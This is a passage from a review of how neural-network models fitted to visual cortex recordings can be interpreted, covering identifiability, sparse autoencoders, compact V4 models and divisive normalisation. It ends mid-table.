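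Even tuning was not fully reproducible between runs. Turishcheva and colleagues measured four standard properties of each model neuron, including how strongly it is tuned to orientation and how much a larger grating suppresses it. They divided the difference between runs by the neurons' distance from the population average, so a run that gave every neuron the average value would score 1. The older readout scored 0.50 to 0.78, and the adaptive penalty scored 0.81 to 1.02. The adaptive penalty therefore produced less reproducible tuning than the older readout, even though it produced the most reproducible clusters and its predicted responses correlated at 0.85 between runs.

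This seems to conflict with the close match Wang and colleagues found between tuning in the network and in the animal, but their figures of 4 and 7 degrees are for the preferred orientation of well-tuned neurons, which is easier to estimate than the strength of tuning across all neurons. Their network also learned from far more data.

In *Learning to cluster neuronal function*, Nellen, Turishcheva and colleagues (2025) built the assumption of cell types into training. They added a term to the loss that pulls each neuron's barcode towards the centre of a cluster while the network continues to learn to predict responses. If discrete types exist, this should help reveal them, and agreement between runs should be highest at the true number of clusters.

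In the marmoset retina, where physiologists already know the cell types, the method's clusters matched the four types in the test almost perfectly (index 0.96). In mouse V1, the extra term roughly doubled the agreement between runs, but there was no clear peak between 5 and 60 clusters. Strengthening the term made the islands look cleaner, but it worsened predictions and did not increase agreement further.

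Nellen and colleagues conclude that excitatory neurons in mouse V1 probably form a continuum. Their retina results make this more credible because they show that the method can find types when they are distinct. But the retina control is fairly easy because its four types are well separated. Simulating dozens of overlapping types with the noise of V1 recordings would show whether the method could miss them. A continuum would also fit Wang and colleagues' finding that barcodes predicted anatomical cell types well above chance but were wrong about two-thirds of the time.

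### Sparse autoencoders

The features in a hidden layer may be hard to read because each unit takes part in several of them. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It is a small second network that rewrites the activity of a layer, x, as a longer list of numbers z, almost all of them zero, and then reconstructs x from that list:

z = TopK( W₁ (x − b) ),  x̂ = W₂ z + b

W₁ and W₂ are tables of learned weights, and b is a list of learned constants. TopK keeps the k largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x̂. Because only a few entries of z can be active at once, each may represent one recognisable property. Researchers have used the method widely on language models.

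*Beyond Black Boxes* (Freeman, Shamash and colleagues, 2025) applied it to POYO+, a transformer trained on calcium recordings from 256 mice. POYO+ is a decoder, which predicts the stimulus or the animal's behaviour from neural activity, the reverse of an encoding model. Its features therefore show how information can be extracted from the cortex and are not candidates for the processing steps between the eye and a neuron.

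The autoencoder expanded 64 hidden units into 192 sparse ones. The best version kept 20 active at a time and reproduced 88.5% of the variance of the original layer. When Freeman and colleagues inserted it into POYO+, the network's accuracy at identifying the direction and speed of drifting gratings fell from about 45% to just over 40%, still far above chance. The sparse units were clearly more selective than the original ones. A typical sparse unit was active for 40% of the 40 combinations of direction and speed, compared with 90% for a typical original unit, but a unit active for 16 gratings is still some way from representing a single property.

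Freeman and colleagues tested the features causally within the network. When they switched off the sparse units associated with one direction of movement, POYO+ became worse at identifying that direction, but its accuracy on the other directions hardly changed. They also found units associated with two types of inhibitory neuron, SST and VIP, which the experimenters had labelled genetically. Switching off the SST units lowered the accuracy of a classifier for that type from 0.73 to 0.56 and left the accuracy for VIP neurons unchanged. SST accuracy did not fall to chance, partly because some units carried information about both types.

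The researchers switched off units in the model, not neurons in a mouse, and found that the selected units matter to the decoders that read them. They chose those units for their association with the same outputs that then got worse, so some loss was expected. It is more informative that the other outputs survived.

The link to cell types is also indirect. In these data each mouse has one genetically labelled type, so a classifier might recognise SST recordings by the number of visible cells or the noise, without using what SST neurons compute. Freeman and colleagues also report that VIP units have more negative weights when a classifier decodes direction, and connect this with the known inhibitory responses of VIP neurons. But a negative weight only means that the unit's activity counts as evidence against a particular direction, so a purely excitatory neuron tuned to the opposite direction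 could produce the same weight.

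## Can different networks fit the same recordings with different computations?

Anyone who reads a brain computation off a fitted network assumes that the recordings leave only one way to produce the responses. The technical term for this condition is identifiability. Let θ stand for all the weights of a network and f_θ(x) for the response it predicts to a stimulus x. The weights are identifiable from a set of stimuli X if

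f_θ′(x) = f_θ(x) for every x in X ⟹ θ′ ~ θ

The symbol ~ means that the two networks differ at most in harmless ways, such as the order of their hidden units.

Identifiability can fail in several ways. Two networks may give the same response to every possible stimulus. They may agree on the stimuli in X and differ elsewhere, or differ even on X but by less than the noise in the recordings. A prediction score does not show which is the case. Two of the digital twins of Lima and colleagues had nearly equal scores but different orientation probes. These two may well make their errors on different images, in which case a longer recording could favour one of them.

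### Mixing the features behind a linear readout

As the previous section showed for the barcodes of mouse neurons, an invertible table M can mix the last layer's features h without changing any prediction, provided that the readout weights W change to match:

W h = (W M⁻¹)(M h)

A neuron with weights (2, 1) and hidden activities (3, 4) has a response of 6 + 4 = 10. If we replace the two features with their sum and difference, 7 and −1, the matching weights are 1.5 and 0.5, and the response is still 10.5 − 0.5 = 10. The first description has two excitatory contributions, while the second has a large excitatory one and a small inhibitory one.

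Whether a network can swap h for M h depends on how it computes h. If the last layer of the core is linear, the swap is always possible, because M can be multiplied into that layer's weights. If the layer ends in rectified linear units, which output relu(z) = max(0, z), it cannot produce most mixtures. Such a unit cannot output the −1 in the example. Except in special cases, it also cannot output the sum of two other units, because the sum usually bends in two places and a single unit bends only once. Applying an invertible M before the rectification gives the same result as applying it afterward, for all inputs, only if M reorders the units and multiplies each by a positive number.

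*Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) treats networks as equivalent if they differ only in the order or scaling of their units. Doubling a unit's incoming weights and threshold doubles its activity, and halving its outgoing weights then restores the network's response. Neither reordering nor rescaling changes which inputs the unit responds to.

A recent result in pure mathematics is fairly encouraging about how much freedom remains after that. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) proves that every architecture of rectified linear units with at least two inputs and at least two units in every hidden layer has an open set of identifiable weights. "Open" means that small changes to these weights leave them identifiable, so the result does not depend on choosing exact values. The network's function can vary in as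 many independent ways as there are weights and thresholds, minus one for each hidden unit, because each hidden unit has one scale that does not affect the function. For example, a network with two inputs, three hidden units and one output has 13 weights and thresholds, so its function can vary in 10 independent ways.

But the same architectures can have open sets of weights that are not identifiable, even when no hidden unit is superfluous, so pruning the network would not help. A researcher could change these weights continuously without changing any response. The theorem also assumes that the researcher knows the architecture and the response to every input, but neuroscientists know neither.

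Whether different filters can produce the same responses also depends on the nonlinearity. Earlier sections described a complex cell whose response E² + O² stays the same when another pair of filters replaces the first. This is possible because the hidden units square their inputs. Rotating the pair of filters leaves the sum of squares unchanged, but would change the response if the units were rectified. Grillo and Montúfar cite work on networks whose units raise their inputs to a power, which shows that if the power is high enough, the units can only be reordered and rescaled without changing the network's output. A researcher who fits rectified units may therefore find one stable pair of filters for a complex cell and attribute its uniqueness to the recordings, when it came from the choice of unit.

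Sparsity narrows the choice in a similar way. A penalty on the summed absolute size of the readout weights favours features that let each neuron use only a few of them. In the example above, the original weights (2, 1) sum to 3. If the mixed features are rescaled so that M is a pure rotation, their weights are 2.12 and 0.71, which sum to 2.83. The penalty is therefore lower for the mixed features, even though the original ones could be the neuron's real inputs. With thousands of neurons, the penalty selects the features that make the weights sparsest overall, which are the right ones only if real neurons also draw on few inputs.

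If two features in the core are identical, the penalty is the same whether a neuron's weight of 1 is placed on one feature or split between them, because the summed size is still 1. Near-duplicates would explain why Turishcheva and colleagues got tidy but inconsistent clusters from a stronger penalty. They conclude that a reliable catalogue of cell types will need new architectures or training methods that improve identifiability.

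### Two networks for one response

A small example shows how two networks can agree on all the data and still describe different circuits. Suppose that a neuron responds to a patch that is brighter or darker than its background. The contrast s is positive for bright patches and negative for dark ones, and the experiment covers the range from −1 to 1. The neuron's response is |s|, so it fires equally to bright and dark. Two networks produce this:

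Network A: r̂ = relu(s) + relu(−s)

Network B: r̂ = 2 · relu(s) − relu(s + 1) + 1

Network A sums the outputs of two units, one that prefers light and one that prefers dark. In network B, both units become more active with light, and one of them inhibits the neuron. Because s + 1 is never negative in the tested range, relu(s + 1) equals s + 1, and network B reduces to 2 · relu(s) − s. This equals s for bright patches and −s for dark ones, which is also the output of network A.

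| Contrast s | A: relu(s) | A: relu(−s) | A: response | B: 2 · relu(s) | B: −relu(s + 1) | B: constant | B: response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | −4 | 1 | 3 |

Hidden-unit attributions differ between the networks, as they did between the two versions of the complex cell. When contrast rises from a baseline of zero to s = 1, network A has one excitatory contribution of +1, while network B has contributions of +2 and −1. A researcher who had fitted network B might report that inhibition shapes the response to light, but one who had fitted network A would find no inhibition. At s = −1, a unit that responds to dark excites the neuron in network A, whereas in network B the response comes entirely from inhibition stopping.

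The two networks compute different functions, but only some stimuli distinguish them. At s = −3, the first responds with 3 and the second with 1. At s = 3, both respond with 3, and they also agree for every brighter patch. Someone who tested only brighter patches would find that both networks generalise perfectly outside the training range and might wrongly conclude that the fit had identified the mechanism.

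Recording a hidden cell that behaves like relu(s) would also fail to distinguish the networks, because both contain that unit. Recording the other unit would distinguish them, since at s = 0.5 it is silent in network A and has an activity of 1.5 in network B. So would a drug that blocks inhibition, which would leave network A unchanged and raise the response of network B at s = 1 from 1 to 3.

When different networks fit the recordings equally well, a penalty on the weights usually determines which one training produces. With the input weights fixed at 1 or −1, the readout weights sum to 2 in network A and 3 in network B, so the penalty favours network A regardless of what the neuron computes. Virgili and Marre make this point about flexible models of the retina, where different penalties lead training to different classes of solution and even a regularised model may generalise poorly.

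### Tests with a known answer

Researchers test how often such mistakes happen by replacing the brain with an artificial system whose workings they know. They record from it, fit models to the recordings, and check whether the best-fitting model works the same way as the system.

Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, did this with image-recognition networks. They did so because, when they compared many networks with recordings from monkey areas V2, V4 and IT, the scores differed very little (standard deviations of 0.016 to 0.023), although some networks used convolution and others attention. Either all these designs are equally good models of the brain, or the comparison cannot distinguish between them.

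The study used six networks in turn as the "brain": three convolutional networks, a recurrent one, a transformer and MLP-Mixer, which mixes information from all parts of the image through fully connected layers. The candidates were the same six designs, so one always matched the target's design. For five of the six targets, the matching candidate had been trained from different random starting weights, and for MLP-Mixer it was an exact copy. A linear readout from each candidate layer predicted the activity of 3,000 units in the target, using 3,200 images of artificial objects and no noise.

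The correct design scored highest for most target layers, but another design scored higher for several layers in three of the networks. Some layers of ResNet18, which has no recurrent connections, looked most like the recurrent network, so a neuroscientist with these data would have inferred feedback where there was none. On an alternative measure, which compares how similarly two layers represent pairs of images, the correct design scored highest every time, but sometimes by a small margin.

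Han and colleagues also measured how much the images matter, using an index that compares the correct design's score with the average of the wrong ones:

index = (correct − wrong) / (correct + wrong)

If the correct design scores 0.8 and the others average 0.6, the index is 0.2 / 1.4, or about 0.14. Photographs and images of objects gave higher index values than textures and noise, even for early layers. This is a problem because one of the standard tests for models of V1 and V2 uses textures and noise. The set of textures had only 135 images, while the others had 3,000 or more, so its small size may explain part of the difference.

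Neuroscientists are less interested in exact designs than in general motifs, such as whether the brain uses something like attention, but the results for motifs were worse. Han and colleagues compared 12 convolutional networks and 14 transformers with three new targets, excluding each target's own design from the comparison. With linear readouts, the two families' scores did not differ significantly for three layers of one convolutional target, six layers of the other and one layer of the transformer. Scores varied so much within each family that the result could depend on which networks a researcher included.

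The candidates were task-optimised networks with fixed features. A fitted network can change its features to match the target, which probably makes it easier for a network with the wrong design to predict as well as one with the right design. In other respects the test was easier than one on real recordings, because it sampled 3,000 units per layer. Han and colleagues estimate that sampling between 1 and 200 would match the coverage of real single-neuron recordings. They also found that AlexNet predicted the monkey recordings about as well as it predicted a second AlexNet. The scores could hardly be higher even if the brain were an AlexNet, so there may be little left to gain from ranking models in this way.

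### Good predictions with spurious features

Noise causes a different failure. Genkin and Engel studied it in *Moving beyond generalization to accurate interpretation of flexible models* (2020), using a model simple enough to interpret. The model describes a neuron's changing activity as the motion of a ball on a landscape. The ball rolls downhill with random kicks, its position sets the firing rate, and each valley is a state in which the neuron tends to stay. Fitting the model means finding the landscape's shape from spikes alone.

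Models trained on simulated spikes from a known landscape found the correct shape fairly early, but further training added dips that the true landscape did not have. The usual safeguard, keeping the model that best predicts held-out data, did not reliably exclude these false dips. The held-out score levelled off on a long plateau, where models with and without the false dips predicted almost equally well. Because the held-out spikes were also noisy, the best-scoring model sometimes had the correct landscape and sometimes a distorted one.

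Genkin and Engel's remedy relies on noise differing between samples while real features stay the same. They split the data in half, fitted each half separately and compared landscapes of equal complexity from the two halves. Features were likely to be real as long as the landscapes agreed, so Genkin and Engel stopped when the landscapes began to diverge. This method recovered the correct shape in simulations. In recordings from monkey visual cortex, where neurons alternate between vigorous and faint firing, it produced a landscape with two valleys, which suggests that the activity switches between two states instead of fluctuating around one.

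The method works because more data would also remove the false dips, which did not appear when Genkin and Engel drew fresh spikes at every training step. Networks A and B are a harder case because each would fit both halves of any experiment within the tested range, however long the recording.

*Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) describes a similar test in a simulated zebrafish. In the true circuit, one population of neurons depends on structured input from another. The best unconstrained model recovered little of this input and instead generated the activity through recurrent connections within the receiving population. A second model was given the list of connections between the two populations, but not their strengths, and it recovered their signs and relative strengths. When the researchers pushed the models into a saturated state and let them settle, the constrained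 model followed the true circuit closely, while the unconstrained one oscillated and decayed at the wrong rate.

### Recording a fraction of the neurons

Experimenters record only a small share of the neurons in a circuit. Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues showed in *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics* (2024) that recording so few can bias a fitted model towards a particular wrong mechanism. They built two artificial circuits that add up an input over time, as an animal might when it weighs evidence. One circuit is a line attractor, in which activity sustains itself through feedback and can hold steady at any level. The other is a feedforward chain, which passes the signal from one pattern of activity to the next without feedback.

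They recorded 5% of the neurons from each circuit and fitted a linear model with five hidden variables. It reproduced both sets of recordings very well, and it identified both circuits as line attractors. The usual test compares the slowest time constant in the fitted model with the next slowest:

score = log₂(τ₁ / τ₂)

Researchers have taken a score above 1 as a sign of a line attractor. Both circuits scored above 6, so the slowest pattern lasted more than 64 times as long as the next, even though the chain has no such pattern.

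The error arises because a small model has to use feedback to fit the data, whether or not the circuit does. If each neuron loses its input after about 10 milliseconds, a chain of 100 neurons can hold a signal for roughly one second, but a chain of five model units can hold it for only 50 milliseconds. To hold it for a second, the five-unit model needs feedback, which lengthens a time constant from τ to τ / (1 − λ), where λ is the strength of the feedback. With λ = 0.99, 10 milliseconds becomes one second.

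The error goes mainly in one direction, since the fitted model recovered a true line attractor even from 5% of the neurons. So the finding does not refute published reports of line attractors in the brain, but it means that a good fit and a high score are not enough to establish one. Qian and colleagues found the same kind of error with other fitting methods, and also when the model had extra hidden units to represent the missing neurons. Nonlinear models could even produce rhythms that the true circuit lacked. Qian and colleagues consider directly perturbing the activity the best test.

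These models describe how activity evolves, not how a stimulus produces a response, but the lesson also applies to fitted networks with recurrent layers, including several of the digital twins. If such a network holds information about earlier video frames in a self-sustaining loop, the loop may reflect the size and design of the layer.

Even a complete recording may not reveal the connections. *Identifying Connectivity Distributions from Neural Dynamics Using Flows* (Kim, Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues, 2026) analyses recurrent networks in which a few hidden variables summarise the activity of many neurons. The recordings determine these variables only up to an invertible mixture, the same freedom as M in the readout. If the external input is constant, its effect also cannot be separated from that of the neurons' thresholds. And in a very large network, neurons that receive the same input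 affect the dynamics only through the average of the connections they send back. Two such neurons with feedback weights of 1 and 1 have the same effect as two with 3 and −1, so whether one of them is inhibitory cannot be determined from the recordings.

A wiring diagram removes much of this freedom. In *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) gave a model all the connections in a simulated circuit but not the properties of its neurons, such as how strongly each responds to its input. For 1,000 neurons, that leaves a few thousand unknown numbers instead of a million possible connections. They trained the model to match the activity of some of the neurons and tested it on the rest. Two of the simulated circuits used real fruit fly wiring, one from the larva's movement system and one from the adult's sense of direction.

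A small number of recorded neurons was enough to predict the others well above chance when the wiring was included, but the predictions failed without it. The number of neurons needed depended on how many dimensions the activity had, not on the size of the circuit, and the theory can indicate which neurons to record next. Recordings of real neurons are needed as well as the wiring, because a connectome often fails to determine the dynamics even when the network also has to perform a specific task, as Beiran reports in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, a talk on the same theory.

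### What a voxel averages away

An fMRI voxel adds another loss, because it reports one number for a very large population. If a voxel's signal v is the average response of its N neurons,

v(x) = (r₁(x) + r₂(x) + … + r_N(x)) / N

then any changes to the individual responses that cancel in the sum leave v the same. With 100,000 neurons, each stimulus gives one equation for 100,000 unknown responses.

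Suppose that half of the neurons in a voxel respond with 10 to vertical stripes and 2 to horizontal ones, and the other half do the reverse. The voxel averages 6 for both orientations, as it would if every neuron responded with 6 to both. A network fitted to this voxel will learn to predict the same response to both orientations, even if every neuron strongly prefers one. Usually the split is not exactly even. If 55% of the neurons prefer vertical, the averages are 6.4 and 5.6, and the network can learn a preference. But a small preference in the voxel could come from strongly tuned neurons split almost evenly between the two orientations, or from weakly tuned neurons that all prefer the same one.

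Averaging can also make a voxel's response look more sophisticated than the responses of its neurons. When a voxel contains equal numbers of light-preferring neurons with the response relu(s) and dark-preferring neurons with the response relu(−s), its signal is proportional to |s|. The voxel seems insensitive to whether a patch is bright or dark, as a complex cell is, but none of its neurons has that property. Similarly, a voxel that responds to both faces and bodies may contain neurons that respond to both, or one group that responds to faces and another that responds to bodies.

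More voxels help only partly, because each one adds an equation but also adds its own neurons to solve for. Slow blood flow also blurs the order of events. St-Yves and colleagues warned, when discussing their multi-branch network, that this blurring may hide a hierarchy between the visual areas.

### Several explanations of one network

All the cases so far involve several networks and one set of recordings. A separate ambiguity remains even when a researcher has chosen a single network and knows all its weights. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compare how neuroscientists and AI researchers deal with it in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. They note that the features found by sparse autoencoders, described in the previous section, are not the only way to divide up a network's activity.

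Two hidden units might have activity (1, 0) for a vertical bar, (0, 1) for a horizontal bar and (1, 1) for a cross. A dictionary with two features, vertical and horizontal, reproduces this activity exactly by describing the cross as both features together. So does a dictionary with a third feature for crosses, in which only one feature is ever active. The network's weights do not determine whether the simplicity of the smaller dictionary matters more than the sparsity of the larger one.

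More than one algorithm can also describe the same network. Network A adds relu(s) and relu(−s), but at most one of them is above zero for any s, so taking the larger of the two would give the same output. A researcher can distinguish these algorithms by intervening to set both units to 1. The network then returns 2, which fits adding and rules out taking the larger. But Hu and colleagues point out that the effect of replacing a unit's activity can depend on how the researcher chooses the replacement, and that other parts of a network sometimes compensate for a part that is switched off.

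More brain data cannot resolve this ambiguity, because the network is already fixed. A claim about the brain also needs separate evidence that the brain uses the same computation, since analyzing the network cannot show this. Hu and colleagues conclude that a mechanism found inside a model is at first only a source of hypotheses about the world outside it.

### Ways to narrow the choice

One reply to these problems is that training tends to find simple solutions, and evolution and development may favour them too. If brains and networks share this bias, a network may find the brain's solution even though others exist. The salamander retina results give this some support, because the network's hidden units resembled interneurons although nothing in the training forced them to.

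It is hard to know in advance when the bias is shared. Qian and colleagues' small model had a strong bias towards feedback that the feedforward chain did not share. Biological circuits also do not always arrive at the same solution. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) points to models of the circuits that generate rhythmic movements, in which very different strengths of the ionic currents produce similar behaviour. Such a circuit may have no single set of values to find, even within one species.

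Another reply is that different training runs often agree, as they did for the hidden units of the retina models. Agreement rules out accidents of the starting weights. But if a penalty favours network A, every run will return network A, even when the recorded neuron works like network B. *Learnable latent embeddings for joint behavioral and neural analysis* (2022) also distinguishes agreement between runs from recovery of the true mechanism, for a method that extracts hidden variables from recordings. Its proof of consistency covers the variables inferred in different runs, but does not yet cover the variables that generated the data.

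Comparing deliberately different networks is more informative than fitting the same one repeatedly. *On Simplicity and Complexity* recommends studying all the models that fit the data and asking which properties they share. Kim and colleagues do this by estimating a distribution of possible connections instead of a single set, choosing the least structured distribution that reproduces the observed dynamics. Comparing only a few networks can easily mislead. In the two-network example, both networks contain relu(s), which suggests that the neuron must receive input from a light-preferring unit. But a third network, 2 · relu(−s) − relu(1 − s) + 1, also equals |s| on the tested range and has no such unit. All three do have a unit that switches on or off at zero contrast, and any network of rectified units needs one to produce the sharp corner in |s|. I would trust a claim about a property that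 every fitting network must have much more than a claim about a particular unit.

Richer stimuli can separate networks that respond differently to some stimuli. *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018) distinguishes generalisation to new measurements of the same stimuli, to new stimuli of the same kind, and to new individuals. Success at one of these levels does not guarantee success at another, and network B shows that even success outside the training range may be luck. Looking for stimuli to which the candidate networks respond differently is more efficient. For example, Han and colleagues suggest testing whether distant parts of an image interact, which would distinguish a densely connected network from one with only local connections. With fitted networks, a computer could search for the image that makes two of them differ most, and the experimenter could then show it to the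 animal. The search will fail if the networks respond identically to every image, as the two versions of the complex cell do.

For those cases, the best remedy is to record from the stages in between. Proofs about hidden variables often leave open how features are mixed, and recording actual cells can also remove that freedom, because each cell has its own response. For example, *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* (2026) covers experiments in which researchers stimulate the brain directly, including one with electrodes in human patients. Under its conditions, the recordings determine the hidden states up to a linear mixture plus a constant, so even this proof does not establish which mixture corresponds to actual cells.

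A model that matches the intermediate states may still not have the right mechanism. *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley* (2026) tested models on the classic equations for how a neuron produces a spike, in which the hidden states describe ion channels that open and close. The models were trained only on the injected current and the voltage. The study concluded that recovering the hidden states does not guarantee that a model has the right rules for how they change. Two models can pass through the same states in the recorded conditions but diverge when disturbed.

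Switching cells on or off tests those rules. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* compares how well recurrent networks predict trials in which experimenters used light to control neurons, when the training data included no such trials. Two biological constraints helped most to keep the predictions accurate: each neuron could only excite or only inhibit its targets, and inhibitory neurons could not connect to other areas. Other realistic details made no significant difference or made the predictions worse.

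## Do smaller or more constrained networks make the computation readable?

A network with millions of weights has too many parts for anyone to follow, and a network with different parts might have fitted the recordings equally well. Researchers have tried to reduce both problems by shrinking the network, building in an operation that physiologists already understand, tying its units to identified cells, or writing its features as ordinary code. Each restriction excludes some solutions in advance, so we can trust what we read in the network only if there was a good reason to exclude them.

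### Compressing a model of monkey V4

Neurons in V4 respond to curves, textures and colours as well as edges, and no single filter predicts their responses well. In *Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex*, Cowley, Stan and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest network that could predict them well. They compressed a model with 60 million parameters into models 5,000 times smaller, one for each neuron.

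The team had described the procedure in a 2023 preprint, *Compact deep neural network models of visual cortex*. They implanted electrodes in V4 of three monkeys and recorded about 50 neurons per session, showing the monkeys roughly 78,000 different images in total. Their large model passes each image through part of ResNet50, a network trained to recognise objects, whose weights stay fixed. Twenty-five smaller networks then predict the neurons' responses from ResNet50's output, and their predictions are averaged. Only these smaller networks are trained on the recordings.

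The researchers chose some of the training images adaptively. Before each session, they ran the ensemble on 500,000 candidate photographs and picked those on which its members disagreed most. Suppose five members predict 10, 10, 11, 9 and 10 spikes for one photograph and 2, 18, 10, 5 and 15 for another. Both averages are 10, but recording the response to the second photograph does more to show which members are wrong. The researchers also made "gaudy" images by setting every colour value in a photograph to either zero or the maximum. For the same number of images, training on these two kinds predicted responses to ordinary photographs better than training on randomly chosen ones.

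Compression took two steps. In the first, called distillation, the large model predicted responses to 12 million photographs, and a small network with five layers of 100 filters learned to reproduce those predictions directly from the pixels. In the second, called pruning, the researchers started with the last layer and removed the filters whose activity varied least across 5,000 photographs, as long as the rest preserved at least 90% of the layer's variance. They then retrained what was left. The median model kept 164 filters, compared with about 150,000 in the ensemble.

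| Model of V4 neurons | Median variance explained, corrected for noise |
|---|---|
| ResNet50 features with a linear readout | 45% |
| Large ensemble | 60% |
| Small network trained directly on the recordings | 11% |
| Small network after distillation and pruning | 55% |

Compression therefore lowered performance by about five percentage points. The small network could represent a good solution, but a few thousand noisy responses were too little data to find it. The 2026 paper also reports strong compression for V1 and the inferior temporal cortex (IT), a later visual area.

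### Returning to the monkeys

Cowley and colleagues used the compact models to choose images for later sessions with two of the monkeys. They could not be sure of recording the same neurons again, so they paired each neuron with the model that best predicted its responses to other images.

The photographs that the models ranked highest out of 500,000 drove the neurons about 2.4 times as strongly as random photographs, and synthesised preferred stimuli drove them about 2.5 times as strongly. The models had predicted a much larger advantage for the synthesised images, over 100 spikes per second on average.

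In subtler tests, the researchers changed photographs slightly to raise or lower a model's output, and the matching neurons' responses rose by 84% or fell by 33% on average. Blurring the patches of a photograph that were most important to the model's output cut the response by 46%, while blurring the same number of pixels in random places cut it by only 4%.

These results are good evidence that the compact models capture what the neurons respond to in photographs. Their predictions for artificial stimuli need more caution, because the models overestimated responses to synthesised images. The researchers also used artificial stimuli when they analysed the inner workings of one model.

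### Inside a dot detector

The dissected model responds most strongly to a few small dots, and its response changes little when the dots' positions change. Its early layers contain no dot-shaped filter with an excitatory centre and an inhibitory surround, although its preference for dots might suggest one.

To find the source of its preference for small dots, the researchers switched off one filter at a time and measured how the response to dots of different sizes changed. With r as the intact model's response to a given dot size and r′ as the response without the filter, both after subtracting their averages over all sizes, their index is

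index = Σ (r′ − r)² / Σ r²

Suppose the intact model responds with 0, 6 and 0 to tiny, small and large dots. Subtracting the average of 2 gives −2, 4 and −2, and the squares of these add up to 24. If removing a filter makes the responses equal for all sizes, the index is 24/24 = 1. If it halves the size preference, the index is 6/24 = 0.25. Doubling the preference would also give an index of 1, so the index should be checked against the response curve.

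One filter in the fourth layer had an index close to 1, and the model's response without it was nearly flat. No single filter in the third layer mattered as much. The researchers could switch off 40 of the 54 third-layer filters together with little effect on size preference. They examined the last 12 filters in this elimination and found a simple computation in six of them:

- Four excitatory filters each respond to one curved corner of a dot and shift their output towards its middle.
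- Two inhibitory filters respond to long, straight edges.

The model adds the outputs of these filters at each position and sets negative sums to zero. Its response depends on whether the four excitatory outputs land at the same position. For example, each output might have a strength of 1 and the threshold might be 2. A small dot brings all four outputs together, so they sum to 4, which is 2 above the threshold. A large dot produces the same total excitation but spreads it across four positions, where each output is below the threshold. Large dots also have longer edges, which activate the inhibitory filters. A tiny dot excites the corner filters too weakly to produce a response.

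The preference for several dots arises later. The fifth layer surrounds the detected dots with a wide region of excitation and a narrower region of inhibition. The two cancel in the middle, leaving an outline around the group. The final spatial weights respond when this outline fits inside them. One dot's outline is too small, and that of a widely scattered group extends too far.

Researchers studying larger networks have rarely been able to give an account like this, tracing the computation from corner to outline and explaining what each part contributes. The other six of the 12 filters seemed redundant or had weaker effects, so the account simplifies even the compact model.

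Cowley and colleagues confirmed that V4 contains dot-selective neurons. They chose five other dot-detecting models and showed a monkey the images these models preferred, along with artificial dots. The five matching neurons preferred particular dot sizes and numbers, and all of them responded more to the photographs their models preferred than to random ones. Four also did so for the synthesised images. The experiment did not test the neuron behind the dissected model, which was in a different monkey. It also did not test the proposed mechanism, which would require finding a dot-selective neuron's inputs and checking that cells tuned to corners excite it while cells tuned to long edges suppress it.

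### Does compression keep the original computation?

The researchers pruned the distilled network, not the large model. The distilled network started from random weights and was trained only on the large model's outputs. It learned its own features from pixels, whereas the large model computes its responses from ResNet50's features. Compression therefore replaced the large model's computation with a simpler one that gives similar outputs, rather than uncovering a small circuit inside the large model.

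That is not a problem if the simpler computation is closer to the brain's. Mitya Chklovskii, a researcher outside the team, told the reporter that the work could help explain human brains if the model replicates strategies found in nature. The model's size alone does not show whether it does. When the researchers pruned from the first layer instead of the last, they obtained a median of 264 filters instead of 164, so "the smallest network" depends on the procedure. The variance rule can also remove a filter that is rarely active but essential for a few images. Researchers could test how much the dot mechanism depends on a single run by repeating the whole compression for one neuron from different starting weights and checking whether the four corner filters return.

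The compact models share similar filters in their first three layers and then narrow sharply, from about 50 filters per layer to between 5 and 10. Cowley and colleagues call this consolidation and regard it as a hallmark of V4 processing. They also built a single network in which all 219 neurons shared the first three layers. It outperformed ResNet50's features with only 10 filters per shared layer, and its accuracy levelled off at around 50 filters per layer. Fixed random filters did worse, so accuracy also depends on the shapes of the shared filters.

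The shared network is convincing evidence that V4 neurons with very different preferences could draw on one small set of early features. The narrowing appeared with either pruning order, but it is harder to interpret because each compact model predicts only one neuron's response, and any model with a single output needs less variety near its end. The 2026 paper also found strong compression in V1 and IT, which could reflect either a general principle of the cortex or the models' single output. Compressing a model of an artificial system that does not narrow would help distinguish these explanations.

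### Building in divisive normalisation

A researcher can insert a known operation into the network and let training set its details, instead of asking afterwards what the layers compute. Burg, Cadena and colleagues (2021) did this with divisive normalisation in *Learning divisive normalization in primary visual cortex*. They used the 166 monkey V1 neurons from an earlier study by Cadena and colleagues, who had suspected that their handwritten Gabor model lacked this operation.

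Their model has a single layer of 32 filters. If yₗ is the output of filter l, with negative values set to zero, the normalised output is

zₗ = yₗ^nₗ / ( σₗ^nₗ + Σₖ pₖₗ · yₖ^nₖ )

The model learns the exponents n, constants σ and weights p from the recordings. The weight pₖₗ sets how strongly filter k suppresses filter l, and the filters with positive weights make up l's normalisation pool. A readout then takes a weighted sum of the normalised outputs for each neuron. Burg and colleagues did not allow negative readout weights, so any suppression has to appear in the denominator, where it can be inspected.

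For example, suppose a vertical filter has an exponent of 2 and a σ of 1. It suppresses itself with a weight of 0.75, and a horizontal filter suppresses it with a weight of 0.25. A vertical grating drives the vertical filter to 2, so its normalised output is 4 / (1 + 3) = 1. Adding a horizontal grating that drives the horizontal filter to 2 lowers the output to 4 / (1 + 3 + 1) = 0.8. The horizontal grating alone would produce no response in the vertical filter, but it reduces the filter's response to the vertical grating by 20%, an effect physiologists call cross-orientation inhibition.

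Burg and colleagues compared the model with three others. The first, a subunit model, leaves out the normalisation stage. The second has equal weights in each pool, as the textbook account assumes. The third is the earlier three-layer network, which they retuned to improve its score.

| Model of V1 neurons | Explainable variance explained |
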